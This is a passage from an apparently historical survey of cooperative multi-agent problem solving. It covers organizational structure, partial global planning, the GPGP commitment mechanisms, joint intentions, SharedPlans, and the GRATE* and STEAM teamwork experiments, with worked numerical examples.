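|---|---|---|
| Extend the inner track | 80 | 20 |
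| Extend the border track | 50 | 90 |

If w is the weight given to the role, and 1 − w the weight given to the data, then

priority of the inner track = 80(1 − w) + 20w = 80 − 60w

priority of the border track = 50(1 − w) + 90w = 50 + 40w.

The two are equal when w = 0.3. The agent follows its data and works on the inner track when w is lower, and helps its neighbour when w is higher. With w = 0 it behaves like the agents in the speech experiment. With w = 1 it follows its role however poor the data is, so a mistaken or outdated role would keep it working on the wrong thing. Corkill and Lesser wanted a balance, because outside direction keeps the network coherent and an agent's own judgement lets it react quickly.

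### Organizational structure

Corkill and Lesser split coordination into two simultaneous activities. The network sets up and maintains an organizational structure, a general pattern of who is responsible for what, who reports to whom, and who talks to whom. Meanwhile, each agent works out for itself what its responsibilities currently require. The structure contains only decisions that apply to many agents and don't quickly go out of date, which Corkill and Lesser call "ballpark" control. In a simple hierarchy, worker agents might each interpret one area and an integrating agent might join the pieces. The structure sets each worker's area and where it sends its results, but the worker chooses which signals to look at first and which results are worth sending.

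Counting messages suggests why such a loose arrangement can be useful. Suppose four agents watch the four quarters of a square, and each builds ten partial tracks. If every agent sends every track to the other three, the network carries 4 × 10 × 3 = 120 messages, and each agent receives 30 tracks besides its own ten. It has to compare each of these with its own hypotheses, and any of them may give it new tasks. Now suppose each agent sends only the tracks that reach a shared border, and only to the agent on the other side. Each quarter borders two others. If two tracks reach each border from each side, the network carries 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 messages, and each agent receives four.

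The difference grows with the size of the network. If 100 agents send everything to everyone, each agent receives 990 tracks. Under the border rule, an agent with four neighbours receives eight tracks, regardless of the network's size.

Any structure that restricts messages depends on a guess about which ones will matter, so the border rule can also withhold something important. In the ghost example, A needed to know about the aircraft that had caused the reflection. If that aircraft had been two regions away, its track would not have crossed A's border, and under the rule A would not have been told about it.

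Corkill and Lesser require any way of coordinating a network to meet three conditions:

- coverage, which means that at least one agent works on every part of the problem;
- connectivity, which means that agents interact in a way that lets them develop their parts and join them into a whole;
- capability, which means that the network can achieve the other two with the computing power and communication it has.

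The conditions conflict in the four-quarter example. If a sensor fails and no agent takes over its corner, coverage is lost. If the agents send nothing across the borders, they may cover the whole square without being able to tell that two half-tracks belong to the same lorry. Sending everything to everyone ensures connectivity, but with 100 agents it may exceed what each one can process. The border rule is meant to keep enough connectivity without exceeding that limit.

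Many arrangements can meet the conditions, and Corkill and Lesser settle for one that is good enough, an approach called satisficing. They borrow March and Simon's comparison between searching a haystack for its sharpest needle and searching it for one sharp enough for sewing.

### No structure suits every situation

An arrangement that works well at first can work poorly when the vehicles or the agents change. Corkill and Lesser consider a hierarchy in which one agent integrates the workers' results. If traffic gathers in a few areas, some workers have too much to do while others are idle, and the network has to redraw the areas. If the integrating agent can't keep up, it may have to pass some decisions down to the workers. If combining the workers' results becomes too difficult, the hierarchy may need a middle layer that first combines results from small groups of areas. In some cases,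 the network might do better to abandon the hierarchy.

The researchers could try different structures on the testbed by changing the agents' interest areas and weights, without rewriting the agents. Corkill and Lesser wanted the network eventually to make these changes itself, which they called organizational self-design. It would watch for signs that its structure had stopped working, propose alternatives, and weigh the drawbacks of reorganizing against those of carrying on. Researchers could prepare a "cookbook" in advance that pairs each kind of situation with a structure, or they could give the network general knowledge about situations and structures and let it devise its own. A single designer agent could do the redesign, or all the agents could share the work while they continued tracking. In 1984 self-design was still a research goal that the agents could not yet carry out.

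Self-design would also need a way to tell why performance had dropped. A lack of reports from an area may mean that it has no vehicles, that a sensor has broken, or that someone has set an agent's interests wrongly. Corkill and Lesser therefore planned a component to diagnose faults in the settings as well as in the hardware. They also planned one to move individual tasks between agents, because a structure that changes slowly can't respond when an agent is briefly overloaded.

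By 1987 the group had combined three mechanisms, which Durfee, Lesser and Corkill described in *Coherent Cooperation Among Communicating Problem Solvers*. An organizational structure gives long-term guidance. A planner in each agent works out sequences of activities for the current situation, instead of choosing one action at a time. Agents also send messages about the state of their own work, so that others can adjust their roles as things develop. In the simulations, the mechanisms were particularly worth their overhead in the more complex situations. One would expect this, since planning and reporting take time and can remove little waste when there is little to coordinate. Messages about an agent's own work were also a step towards partial global planning, in which agents exchange their plans.

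### Relevance, timeliness and completeness

An organizational structure determines who should generally talk to whom, but an agent with a half-finished track still has to decide whether to send it now. Durfee, Lesser and Corkill judged such messages by three properties. Relevance is how much a message agrees with the network's final answer. Timeliness is how much it can affect what the receiver is doing when it arrives. Completeness is the fraction of the whole answer it contains.

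The two aircraft sensors show that a message can be long and early but still wrong. B's track covers six of the aircraft's ten points and is relevant because all of it belongs to the final answer. A's false track has seven points, so it looks more complete than B's, but it presents part of a real flight as a reflection. If A had sent it first, it might have distracted B, as the noisy agent distracted the others in the speech experiment.

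B also has to choose when to send. It could send a new version each time it adds a point, starting with a track of two points, but that takes five messages, and the later ones repeat everything in the earlier ones. It could wait until it can't extend the track any further and send one message, at time 10 or later, but by then A may have spent a long time elaborating its ghost. Or it could send the first short piece and then the finished track. This takes two messages, and the first is enough to suggest to A early on where the aircraft went, but it is more likely to be wrong because it rests on very few points.

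The best choice depends on the rest of the network. An early fragment may help A and does almost no harm if A is idle, but it interrupts A's work if A is busy with good data. B can only estimate whether a fragment is relevant, because nobody knows the final answer until the agents have finished. No rule about message length or timing can therefore guarantee that agents send only useful results, so the researchers gave the agents information about each other's work to improve their estimates.

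### What simulated tracking can show

In a simulator, the researchers know where every vehicle really is, so they can measure exactly how far the agents' map is from the truth. They can also rerun the same vehicles and sensor errors under a different organization, so they can attribute a change in performance to the organization. Either would be very hard in a field test with real lorries. The testbed was therefore well suited to showing that a policy wastes effort and to finding situations in which one organization outperforms another.

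The simulations don't show how common those situations are in real networks. If an experimenter gives one agent very noisy data and its neighbour very clean data, distraction will hurt performance badly, and a policy that prevents it will look valuable. In a real network with uniformly good sensors, the same policy might never save as much work as it adds. Lesser also notes that the main experimental tests of FA/C all came from interpreting sensor data or speech. In those problems there is one true state of affairs, and different agents collect evidence about it from different places. Agents designing a house have no such outside evidence that a floor plan was a mistake.

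The simulated world was simplified too. Lesser's *Coordination in Distributed Problem-Solving Networks*, a project report covering the years from 1989, describes large changes to make the testbed more realistic. The new version could generate more realistic ghosts and correlated distortions of signals, and it modelled how a signal weakens with distance from the sensor. Agents could also save time by using quicker, rougher methods and accepting a less precise or less certain answer.

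Correlated distortions matter particularly for FA/C. B could expose A's ghost because B's sensor did not pick up the same reflection. If an echo or a fault had affected both sensors in the same way, both agents would have reported a vehicle in the same wrong place, and each report would have made the other more credible.

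## Exchanging plans, 1987–1995

The 1989 survey warned that agents need more than a message channel to work as a team, and the behaviour of the tracking agents in the testbed supported this. They could exchange results but had no information about what the others planned to do. Durfee and colleagues wanted each agent to take its neighbours' planned actions into account whenever it chose its own, instead of leaving coordination to a separate layer of the program.

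From 1987, Durfee and Lesser had agents tell one another their intentions directly, in the form of plans.

### Planning everything in advance

In multi-agent planning, one or more agents plan every action and interaction of the whole group before anybody acts. Such a plan would have prevented the duplicated contracts for the lorry on the border, because a planning agent would have seen both.

In Michael Georgeff's (1983) method, each agent makes its own plan and sends it to a central agent. The central agent looks for steps that could interfere, works out which of these could stop another agent from continuing, and groups the unsafe steps together. It then inserts messages into the plans so that those steps don't overlap. If two agents need the same lathe, for example, one agent's plan gets an instruction to wait until the other sends a message that it has finished.

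Cammarata, McArthur and Steeb applied central planning to simulated air traffic, but let the aircraft choose the planner. Aircraft on conflicting courses chose one aircraft, sent it their flight plans, and let it change its own route. If the new route caused another conflict, they repeated the process. Choosing the aircraft that knew most about the others' plans usually worked well. In very complex situations, however, that aircraft had more data than it could handle, and choosing the one with the most room to manoeuvre worked better.

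All of this takes time, and the situation may change before the plan is ready or while the agents are carrying it out. Durfee describes two remedies. Agents can prepare alternative plans in advance, but then someone has to check how they combine. If two agents each have three points at which events could go either way, each has eight possible courses of action, and together they have 64 combinations to check. Or the agents can watch for deviations, stop everyone when one occurs, and plan again, which takes a lot of work if it happens often. Rosenschein and Genesereth showed that when agents may have wrong information, no strategy can guarantee that they will arrive at the same plan.

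Waiting for a complete plan still makes sense in air traffic control, where an uncoordinated action can kill people. Agents that track vehicles can usually recover from a mistake, such as analysing the same signals twice, so they lose more by waiting.

### Partial global planning

Durfee and Lesser's method, partial global planning, lets agents plan and act at the same time. Each agent keeps one or more partial global plans (PGPs), which describe what it believes a group of agents plans to do and how those plans fit together. Agents can revise their PGPs. Two agents may have different PGPs for the same group, and neither has to wait until they agree.

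An agent begins with a local plan for its own work. Agents that only react to events can't take part, since they have no plans to report. In the testbed, a major step in a local plan extended a track by one time frame, the period covered by one batch of sensor data. Each major step might take several smaller actions, such as analysing the new signals, filtering out noise and joining the right signals to the track. The agent estimates roughly when each major step will finish and what it will produce.

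Each agent leaves the smaller actions out of its own plan to make a node plan, which has an objective, such as a particular track, and a sequence of major steps with their expected start times, end times and results. The agents coordinate only these major steps because the details change too often to be worth sending.

The ordinary organizational structure divides up the tracking. A second set of rules, the meta-level organization, divides up the work of coordinating it by specifying whose node plans each agent sees and who has the authority to change them. One agent might collect all the node plans and send back a joint plan, or every agent might receive the others' plans and work out a joint plan for itself.

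An agent that receives node plans looks for objectives that could be parts of a larger one. If A is following a vehicle towards the border and B is following one away from it, they may be working on the same track. Durfee and Lesser call the larger objective a partial global goal, because the agents may know only some of its parts. Recognizing one requires interpretation, like recognizing a vehicle from its signals. For example, A's track might fit either of two tracks on B's side.

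Once an agent has found a shared goal, it merges the node plans into one PGP. It can then look for duplicated steps, a better order, and results worth sending early. It then changes its own local plan to match the PGP.

### A two-agent timetable

An invented example shows how merging can save time. A lorry crosses from A's region into B's over eight time frames. A's sensor covers frames 1 to 5 and B's covers frames 4 to 8, so both cover frames 4 and 5. A has clean data and needs 2 units of time per frame, while B has noisy data and needs 4. If B knew where A had located the lorry near the border, it could discard many false signals and would need only 3 units per frame. A message takes 1 unit to arrive, and joining two partial tracks also takes 1 unit.

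| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Before merging | frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (time 0–10) | frames 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 (time 0–20) |
| After merging | frames 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (time 0–10) | frame 8 (0–4), frame 6 (4–7), frame 7 (7–10) |

To reorder the steps, the agent making the joint plan rates each one by whether another agent has probably already done it, how long it will take, and how much its result will help others. It then goes through each agent's list and swaps a step with the highest-rated later one if the later one is rated higher. If this raises the arrangement's total rating, the agent keeps the new order and tries again.

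The nearer A's frames are to the border, the more they help B, so frame 5 has the highest rating and frame 1 the lowest. One swap exchanges frames 1 and 5, and another exchanges 2 and 4. B's steps for frames 4 and 5 get low ratings because A will finish both frames by time 4, so B drops those steps. At time 2, A sends the lorry's position in frame 5, which B receives at time 3. B works on frame 8 in the meantime, so it has the position before it starts on frames 6 and 7.

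| | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent analysing frames | 30 | 20 |
| Frames analysed twice | 2 | 0 |
| Idle time, both agents together | 11 | 3 |
| Complete track ready | 21 | 12 |

Of the 10 units of work saved, 8 come from B dropping the duplicated frames and 2 from the early message. Most of the earlier idle time was A waiting for B to finish. The swapping procedure stops when another round of swaps brings no improvement, so it can miss a better order that is completely different.

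The joint plan also includes a solution construction graph, which specifies which agent will send which partial track to whom. To build it, the planning agent finds the two pieces that any agent can join earliest, treats the result as a new piece, and repeats this until one piece is left. Suppose a third agent, C, will finish a continuation of the same track at time 20. B can join A's piece to its own by time 12 and send the result to C, which completes the whole track at 21. If A and B each sent their own piece to C, C would have to do two joins after time 20 and would finish at 22.

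### Counterproposals

Agents can also use PGPs to move work to an idle neighbour. Suppose B has to track a second lorry after time 10, in six steps of 3 time units each. B alone would finish at time 28. It sees from A's plan that A will be free at time 10, so it draws up a PGP in which A takes three of the steps, and sends it to A.

But A has just received 6 units of other work, which will keep it busy until 16. If it took three of B's steps, it would finish at 25. So A returns a modified plan in which it takes only two and B does four. Both agents would then finish at 22, ignoring message time.

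In the Contract Net, A could have bid for a task or refused it, but the protocol had no step for suggesting a different division. Durfee and colleagues add that a PGP shows how the subproblem fits into the group's work, which helps the recipient judge how to respond. Such exchanges can take a long time, so the agents have to weigh the benefit of a better division against the time spent reaching it.

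### Good enough plans

Planning is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes. If making and exchanging plans takes each agent 2 units in the lorry example, the track is ready at time 14 instead of 12, still much earlier than 21. But suppose that B's data is as clean as A's, so that both agents need 2 units per frame with or without help. Without a joint plan, each agent analyses its five frames by time 10 and the joined track is ready at 12. With a joint plan, each analyses four frames and the track is ready at 10, or at 12 once planning is included. The total work is also 20 units either way, because the 4 units spent on planning equal the 4 saved on analysis.

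Revising plans can be wasteful in the same way. If A needs 3 units for frame 5 instead of 2, B gets the position at time 4, when it needs it, so A has no reason to report the delay. Durfee warns that reports of small changes can cause a chain reaction, in which each agent adjusts its plan and then tells the others about it. But if agents never report changes, they end up relying on plans that nobody is following. In the testbed, the designer therefore sets how far an agent may depart from its timetable before it has to tell the others.

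In the testbed, according to Lesser, partial global planning significantly improved the network's performance. Agents avoided redundant work, produced and sent useful results in time, and used idle processors to help overloaded agents. Durfee and colleagues report that agents also coordinated better when they understood their own work better, for example when they could estimate how long their steps would take or predict their next goals. This information gives neighbouring agents a better basis for planning.

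Durfee and Lesser used quick, approximate procedures for ordering the steps in agents' plans. They did not seek optimal plans because a complete and current view of the network was hard to obtain, and the best plan would soon have been out of date. They accepted that the agents might never settle on a stable set of plans. Durfee considers this approach suitable where a group can tolerate and recover from some uncoordinated activity, but not for air traffic control, where agents need guarantees before they act.

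### Describing tasks in general terms

Partial global planning grew out of one simulated problem. When the Massachusetts group tried to use it on other problems, they found that it depended on relationships between subproblems that existed in the testbed. It also could not handle physical resources such as machines in a factory. Agents exchanged complete schedules at one fixed level of detail, and an outside program decided when they had finished.

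Decker and Lesser (1995), in *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms*, replaced partial global planning with a set of separate mechanisms called generalized partial global planning. They left each agent's own scheduler in place and added a coordination module that gives the scheduler extra information and constraints. The project report *Coordinated Negotiated Search* explains that in many real applications, people want to improve an existing program rather than replace it.

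The mechanisms rely on TÆMS (Task Analysis, Environment Modeling, and Simulation), a general way of describing work as a tree. The top of the tree is a group of related tasks with a deadline, and the bottom consists of methods, which are pieces of work that each have a duration and a quality. A method can be a computation or something a person does, such as taking an X-ray. The tree also contains rules for calculating a task's quality from its parts. Under the "min" rule, a task is only as good as its worst part, so all the parts have to be done, while under the "max" rule the best part counts, so one is enough.

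Links between tasks describe how they affect each other:

- *enables* means that one task has to be finished before another can produce any quality;
- *facilitates* means that finishing one task first makes another quicker or better;
- *hinders* means that finishing one task first makes another slower or worse.

Redundancy appears when several agents have methods for the same task under a "max" rule. The full tree describes the real situation, but each agent starts with only its own view, which may be incomplete or wrong.

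Decker and Lesser give a small example with two agents, A and B. Either can do a shared job, S, in 5 units of time with quality 100. Only B can do P, which takes 4 units and has quality 50, and R, which takes 5 units and has quality 100. P facilitates S, which means that if P is finished first, S takes half the time and has 1.5 times the quality.

Without coordination, A does S straight away. B does P, then S in 2.5 units, then R, and finishes at 11.5. If the agents know about the links, A can take S and leave P and R to B, which then finishes at 9. If a message takes 1 unit, A gets the result of P at time 5 and finishes S at 7.5. A would finish S earlier by starting at once, but waiting halves its work, and the group has to wait for B anyway. The extra quality makes no difference here because the group follows the "min" rule, and P still has quality 50.

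### Mechanisms and commitments

The original set has five mechanisms, and a designer can use any combination of them:

1. Agents tell each other about those of their private tasks that are linked to tasks the other agents know about.
2. Agents send results. They can send only those they have promised, add the final results of each task group, or send everything.
3. If several agents plan to do the same method, all but one withdraw.
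4. If an agent's task enables another agent's task, the agent promises to finish it by a certain time.
5. If an agent's task facilitates another agent's task, the agent makes the same kind of promise but can break it more easily.

In the example, A learns through mechanism 1 that P exists and will help with S. Under mechanism 5, B promises to finish P by time 4 with a quality of at least 50. Under mechanism 3, both agents first announce that they will do S, then wait long enough for any competing announcement to arrive. They keep the promise with the highest quality or, if the qualities are equal, the one whose method has the lowest identification number. Since both agents apply the same rule, B can withdraw without sending another message. But if A's announcement is lost, both agents may do S.

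Mechanisms 3 to 5 produce commitments, which are promises to do a task to a certain quality, sometimes by a certain time, and to send the result to the agents relying on it. Commitments can be much shorter than the full schedules that the earlier agents exchanged. B tells A when P will be ready, but not how it will do P or what else it has planned.

An agent's scheduler treats commitments as constraints. If it cannot satisfy them all, it returns several schedules, and the coordination module compares the best one overall with the best one that keeps the commitments. The module can break a commitment if the gain is larger than the loss, in which case it informs the other agents and may offer a later time or a lower quality. Estimating the loss is difficult because a promise may be worth more to the recipient than to the agent that made it. Decker and Lesser therefore suggest that recipients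 report the higher value back.

A broken commitment could force another agent to break one of its own, and so on. Decker and Lesser observed that such chains generally didn't form, because agents broke their least important promises first, could often find another way to do the work, and had too little time to keep rearranging their schedules.

### When coordination pays for itself

Decker and Lesser tested the mechanisms on randomly generated task structures. In one experiment, they gave the same 300 problems to coordinated agents using all five mechanisms and to uncoordinated agents that broadcast every result. The coordinated agents achieved 1.14 times the quality of the uncoordinated agents on average.

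| | Coordinated agents better | Uncoordinated agents better | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final quality | 21% | 8% | 71% |
| Time spent on tasks | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| Missed deadlines | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Finishing time | 58% | 9% | 33% |

(For time spent and finishing time, the comparison went first to any group that had both higher quality and fewer missed deadlines.)

Coordinated and uncoordinated agents achieved the same quality on most problems, so the main benefit of coordination was less redundant work. The problems also had few *enables* links, few tasks that needed all their parts, and little deadline pressure, which suited uncoordinated agents.

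Decker and Lesser also gave the problems to a central scheduler that could see everything. It achieved higher quality than the coordinated agents on 57 percent of the problems and lower quality on 7 percent, and the agents reached 85 percent of its quality on average. This is a fairly good result for agents with partial views, but it also shows that a central planner can do better on small problems. They kept the problems small so that the central scheduler could finish in a reasonable time. They didn't count the effort of collecting its information, and no tasks changed while the agents were working. The experiment therefore left out the main difficulties said to make central planning impractical.

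Other experiments tested when particular mechanisms were useful. With four agents, switching on the mechanism for *facilitates* links changed the quality in only 102 of 234 problems, but the improvement among those was statistically significant. When Decker and Lesser increased the share of tasks that needed all their parts, coordinated agents gained a larger advantage over uncoordinated ones. One missing result can spoil such a task, whereas an agent can often complete a task that needs only one of its parts without knowing what the others are doing.

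They also tried a sixth mechanism, for balancing workloads. Each agent includes its current load in its commitments, and when several agents offer to do the same job on otherwise equal terms, the one with the least work gets it. The mechanism made little difference in most of the random problems because they already spread the work fairly evenly. The more uneven the workloads were, the more likely the agents were to finish sooner with the mechanism than without it.

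Decker and Lesser ran all 72 combinations of the five mechanisms' settings in 63 randomly chosen environments and grouped the results into five styles. Agents that sent no messages finished slightly sooner than average, but did more work and achieved lower quality. Agents with all the mechanisms communicated a little more than average, did much less work and achieved better quality. Agents that ignored *facilitates* links achieved about the same quality as those with all the mechanisms. However, only half of the experiments had such links, and the links were only moderately strong, so the mechanism for handling them might matter more elsewhere.

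The agents in these experiments worked on abstract tasks, never deliberately lied and always believed each other. The mechanisms also need a program, written for each application, that finds the links between agents' tasks. In the vehicle testbed, this program could use a map of where the sensors overlapped. In the random problems, Decker and Lesser modeled it as an action that took a fixed time and found the links correctly, so the results do not show how well agents would coordinate if the program missed some.

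## Commitments among agents with their own goals, 1985–1999

Decker and Lesser's agents could trust each other completely, and most earlier systems also gave all their agents a common purpose. In *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth criticized researchers for taking that purpose for granted. They called agents that shared a purpose benevolent. The term refers to the components of earlier systems "that had an assumed common interest", according to a Hebrew University page about early research there. Assuming a common purpose is reasonable when one organization designs every agent, but agents that belong to different companies may want different things.

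Suppose two neighbouring tracking stations have different owners. A station loses 2 by sending a partial track and gains 5 by receiving the other station's track. The table shows one station's net gain.

| | Other station sends | Other station doesn't send |
|---|---|---|
| Send | 3 | −2 |
| Don't send | 5 | 0 |

Each station gains 2 by withholding its track, whatever the other does. If both withhold their tracks, each gets 0, although each would get 3 if both sent them. Functionally accurate cooperation can't start here because neither station has a reason to send its partial results.

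CDPS researchers answered that cooperation doesn't require benevolence. Jennings (1992), in *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*, cites Durfee and colleagues, as well as Robert Axelrod, who studied repeated games, for the view that self-interest is the basis of cooperation. This can work if the stations expect to meet again. Suppose each station stops sending for good once the other lets it down, and that there is a probability p of another exchange after each one. Sending every time is then worth

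3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p).

A station that withholds a track gains 5 once and nothing afterwards, so sending is better when p is above 0.4. If the stations will probably never meet again, they have no self-interested reason to help each other.

How well the answer works also depends on what benevolence means. Some researchers call an agent benevolent if it grants every request for help, which Contract Net agents don't, because they can decline to bid or refuse a directed award. But Rosenschein and Genesereth meant agents whose goals are the same or don't conflict, and Smith's agents fit that description, since managers trust the bids they receive. Sandholm's haulage centres came closer to meeting the criticism, since each traded only when it gained, but they still had to report their costs honestly.

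Agents that want to work together also need to know what they owe one another if one changes its mind. In the 1990s, several researchers tried to define these obligations exactly.

### Joint intentions

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and follow the same rules, but they aren't a team. In the convoy, A leads B until B knows the way home. Suppose each driver intends to do its part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realizes that it doesn't know where B lives, it has to give up the goal of leading B there, and the agreement doesn't stop it from speeding off. If B recognizes the way, it can pull over to enjoy the scenery without telling A.

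The arrangement can also fail when neither of these things happens. If B stops because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may expect this and so be afraid to stop. The possibility of a private discovery makes each driver's behaviour hard to interpret.

Levesque and colleagues first define commitment for a single agent. An agent is committed to a goal p if it believes p isn't true yet, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes p is true or never will be. It may have a reason q for the goal, and can give up the goal if q no longer holds.

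This definition cannot be extended to a team just by replacing belief with mutual belief, which means that both agents believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. If A alone discovers that p is impossible, it stops wanting p, but the definition would require both agents to keep wanting p until they mutually believe that it is impossible. The definition also cannot release the agents whenever mutual belief breaks down, because any doubt about the other agent would then end the agreement.

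Levesque and colleagues solve this with a weak goal. An agent has p as a weak goal if one of these is true:

- it doesn't believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true;
- it believes that p is true, and wants both agents to believe this mutually;
- it believes that p will never be true, and wants both agents to believe this mutually.

Later versions of the theory also cover an agent that discovers the goal is no longer relevant. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal p if they mutually believe that p isn't true yet and that both want it to be. They must also keep mutually believing that each has p as a weak goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible, or that q, the condition that makes p relevant, no longer holds.

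Levesque and colleagues prove that each agent in a joint commitment is also individually committed to the goal. An agent can't give up the goal because it suspects that the other has, only because of what it learns about the goal itself. If it privately discovers that the goal is impossible, the joint commitment ends, but the agent still has to make the discovery known. This usually requires a message, so the theory predicts when teammates will communicate.

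Two agents have a joint intention when they are jointly committed to doing something together while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. The need for mutual belief is why people say "ready" before lifting a piano and "uh-huh" while taking instructions. A joint intention doesn't commit either agent to its own part in isolation, so if one can't lift its end of the piano, the other has no reason to lift the opposite end.

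### SharedPlans

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus published another account, SharedPlans, in 1996. They added a kind of individual intention, which they called *intending that*, instead of using a joint mental state. An agent can intend to do something itself, and it can also intend that its teammates or the whole group succeed, which gives it a reason to help them.

Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, summarizes the conditions for a full SharedPlan. All members mutually believe that each intends the group to do the job, and they agree on a recipe, a set of actions that together accomplish it. For each step, some member or subgroup has a full plan of its own. The others intend that member or subgroup to succeed and believe it has a way of doing the step, but they don't need to know the details.

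Groups rarely have all this at the start, so Grosz and Kraus also define partial SharedPlans. The recipe may be incomplete, nobody may have taken on a step, or members may not yet know enough about one another's plans. If nobody has taken on a step, the members intend that someone do it, which may lead one of them to volunteer or to persuade somebody else.

### A table and a locked door

Suppose A and B agree to carry a table into a meeting room. A walks ahead, finds the door locked, decides the job is impossible and leaves. B keeps waiting beside the table.

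If A and B had only individual intentions, A made no mistake, because it gave up a goal it believed was impossible and had not committed to anything more.

Under joint intentions, if A believed the table could never get into the room, it could give up the goal, but it should have told B. If A thought that somebody might have a key, it was still committed to moving the table and shouldn't have left.

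Under SharedPlans, A and B had a partial plan with no step for opening a locked door. A intended that the two of them move the table, so it had reason to complete the plan by finding a key or another entrance. It also had reason to tell B, who might have the key and couldn't help with the next step without knowing about the problem. A mistakenly treated the failure of one recipe as the failure of the whole job.

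The theories therefore give A different reasons to speak. In Tambe's account of SharedPlans, A speaks because the group can't do the next action unless everybody knows how the last one ended, and A has to work this out from how the actions depend on each other. Joint intentions require A to tell B even if nothing remains to be done, and A needs no such reasoning. But joint intentions alone don't require A to look for a key before giving up.

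Other theorists base A's duty on the agreement itself. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* describes several accounts in which agreements, and the obligations they create, distinguish group activity from a sum of individual acts. On such an account, A owes B an explanation because A agreed to help, regardless of what it wants now. Generalized partial global planning also had agents report broken commitments, but the designer built in that rule without deriving it from a definition of teamwork.

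### Faults in an electricity network

Jennings had written a system called GRATE to coordinate the programs, or agents, that monitored an electricity network in northern Spain. When something unexpected happened, the agents continued with work that another agent knew was obsolete, dropped tasks without telling the agent that had asked for them, or waited for results that no agent was producing.

Jennings therefore developed a model called joint responsibility and built it into a new version, GRATE*. In this model, agents commit jointly to the plan as well as the goal. They can drop the goal for the reasons Levesque and colleagues give. They can drop the plan if it will no longer produce the result, if one of its actions has become impossible, or if someone has not done an action as agreed. In the table example, a locked door would end the plan but not necessarily the goal. An agent that drops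 either one stops its related work, looks for a remedy, and tells the others what happened and what it proposes.

The agent that notices the need for joint work leads the team and proposes a time for each action. If the time clashes with the recipient's existing plans, the task with the higher priority gets the slot. In Jennings's example, an agent has a check planned for times 19 to 29 and an update for 38 to 44. It then accepts a more important job from 20 to 35, which pushes the check back to 36 and the update to 47. If the new job had been less important, the agent would have offered the leader a later time.

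The experiments simulated three agents diagnosing a fault. One monitored the network, one identified the faulty equipment and one worked out which area had lost power. Jennings compared three kinds of group:

- responsible agents, which followed the whole model;
- implicit groups, which formed no team but sent each other data that their records marked as useful to the recipient;
- selfish agents, which formed teams and plans like the responsible ones, but stopped without telling anyone when they discovered a problem.

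Jennings measured wasted effort as the number of processing cycles between the event that made the work pointless and the moment an agent stopped. Each result was an average of 100 runs, and the chance of a problem varied from 0 to 100 percent. The responsible agents wasted significantly less effort than the other groups, and the selfish agents wasted the most. Wasted effort grew as problems became more likely, but much more slowly for the responsible agents.

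One case shows where the difference came from. The monitoring agent checks the network in rounds of seven cycles, and the diagnosis takes 68 cycles. If the fault disappears at cycle 10, the monitoring agent notices when its second round ends at cycle 14. In a responsible group, its message reaches the diagnosing agent at cycle 15, so that agent wastes 5 cycles. In a selfish group, the diagnosing agent finishes the diagnosis and wastes about 58.

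The implicit groups did just as well as the responsible ones here, because the other agents had an interest in knowing that the fault had gone. They did badly when an agent discovered something about its own work. If the diagnosing agent found that it had too little data to reach a diagnosis, it stopped without telling the others, and the monitoring agent would have waited forever for a result. Jennings had to impose a limit of 80 cycles, so the measured gap between the two kinds of group depends partly on that choice.

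Forming a team also took time. When a message took one cycle, the responsible agents began joint work at cycle 19, while the first agent in an implicit group began at cycle 7. When a message took 15 cycles, the responsible agents began at cycle 131. Each extra cycle of message delay postponed the start by eight cycles, and with the slowest messages, forming the team took longer than the diagnosis. Jennings and Mamdani (1999), in *Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments*, stress that the model doesn't depend on any one planning method, so a quicker protocol could shorten team formation. The implicit groups started quickly because their designer had settled most questions in advance. Such groups may be the better choice where problems are rare.

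Jennings concludes that self-interest may explain why agents start to cooperate but shouldn't govern how they behave afterwards. The experiment shows how much silence harms the group, but Jennings programmed the selfish agents to be silent. An agent that expected to need the same partners for the next fault might send them one message out of self-interest, just as the two tracking stations would keep exchanging tracks.

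### Helicopters that waited forever

Tambe's agents flew simulated helicopters in military training exercises. At first, the programmers wrote separate coordination rules for each situation, and the agents failed in several ways during the exercises of 1995 and 1996. A commander broke off an attack and flew home without telling its company. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot processed its orders early and flew off alone.

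Tambe replaced these special rules with STEAM, a set of 283 general rules based mainly on joint intentions. Before a joint activity, the leader broadcasts a request, and the activity starts once every member has confirmed. An agent that learns that the activity has succeeded, failed or become irrelevant must update the team's shared beliefs before stopping. Like SharedPlans, STEAM builds a hierarchy, in which the whole team commits to the mission and smaller groups commit to parts of it.

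STEAM agents also represent how the roles combine. Scouting needs both a scout and a group that waits for its report, so the agents can infer that the activity has failed if either is missing. They then look for a replacement with the right abilities and no critical duty elsewhere, and the company flies home if there is none.

Confirming everything takes a great many messages, so Tambe let agents decide whether each one was worthwhile. Suppose an activity is worth B to the team, a message costs C, and poor coordination costs M. Let t be the probability that the others don't already know the news. Sending the message is worth B − C, and staying silent is worth B − tM on average, so the agent sends it if

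tM > C.

For example, suppose C is 2. In clear weather, the other pilots can probably see that they have reached a point on the route, so t might be 0.05. If M is 10, tM is 0.5, which is less than C, and the agent stays silent. The other pilots may be just as likely to have seen an enemy tank, but if M is 200 for a tank, tM is 10 and the agent reports it. STEAM used only rough values such as low, medium and high, and programmers had to supply C and M.

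Tambe compared three teams with the same costs. The balanced team used the rule, the cautious team always communicated, and the reckless team sent only messages that could prevent very costly failures. Four attack helicopters flew under six conditions that varied in visibility, radio access and the cost of messages. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed, at first because it got stuck on the way to the battle position.

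In a separate transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, so even the balanced team sent more than it needed. But when some helicopters arrived late at the meeting point, the reckless team went wrong while the balanced team coped. The extra messages were useful mainly when something unexpected happened, as in Jennings's experiments.

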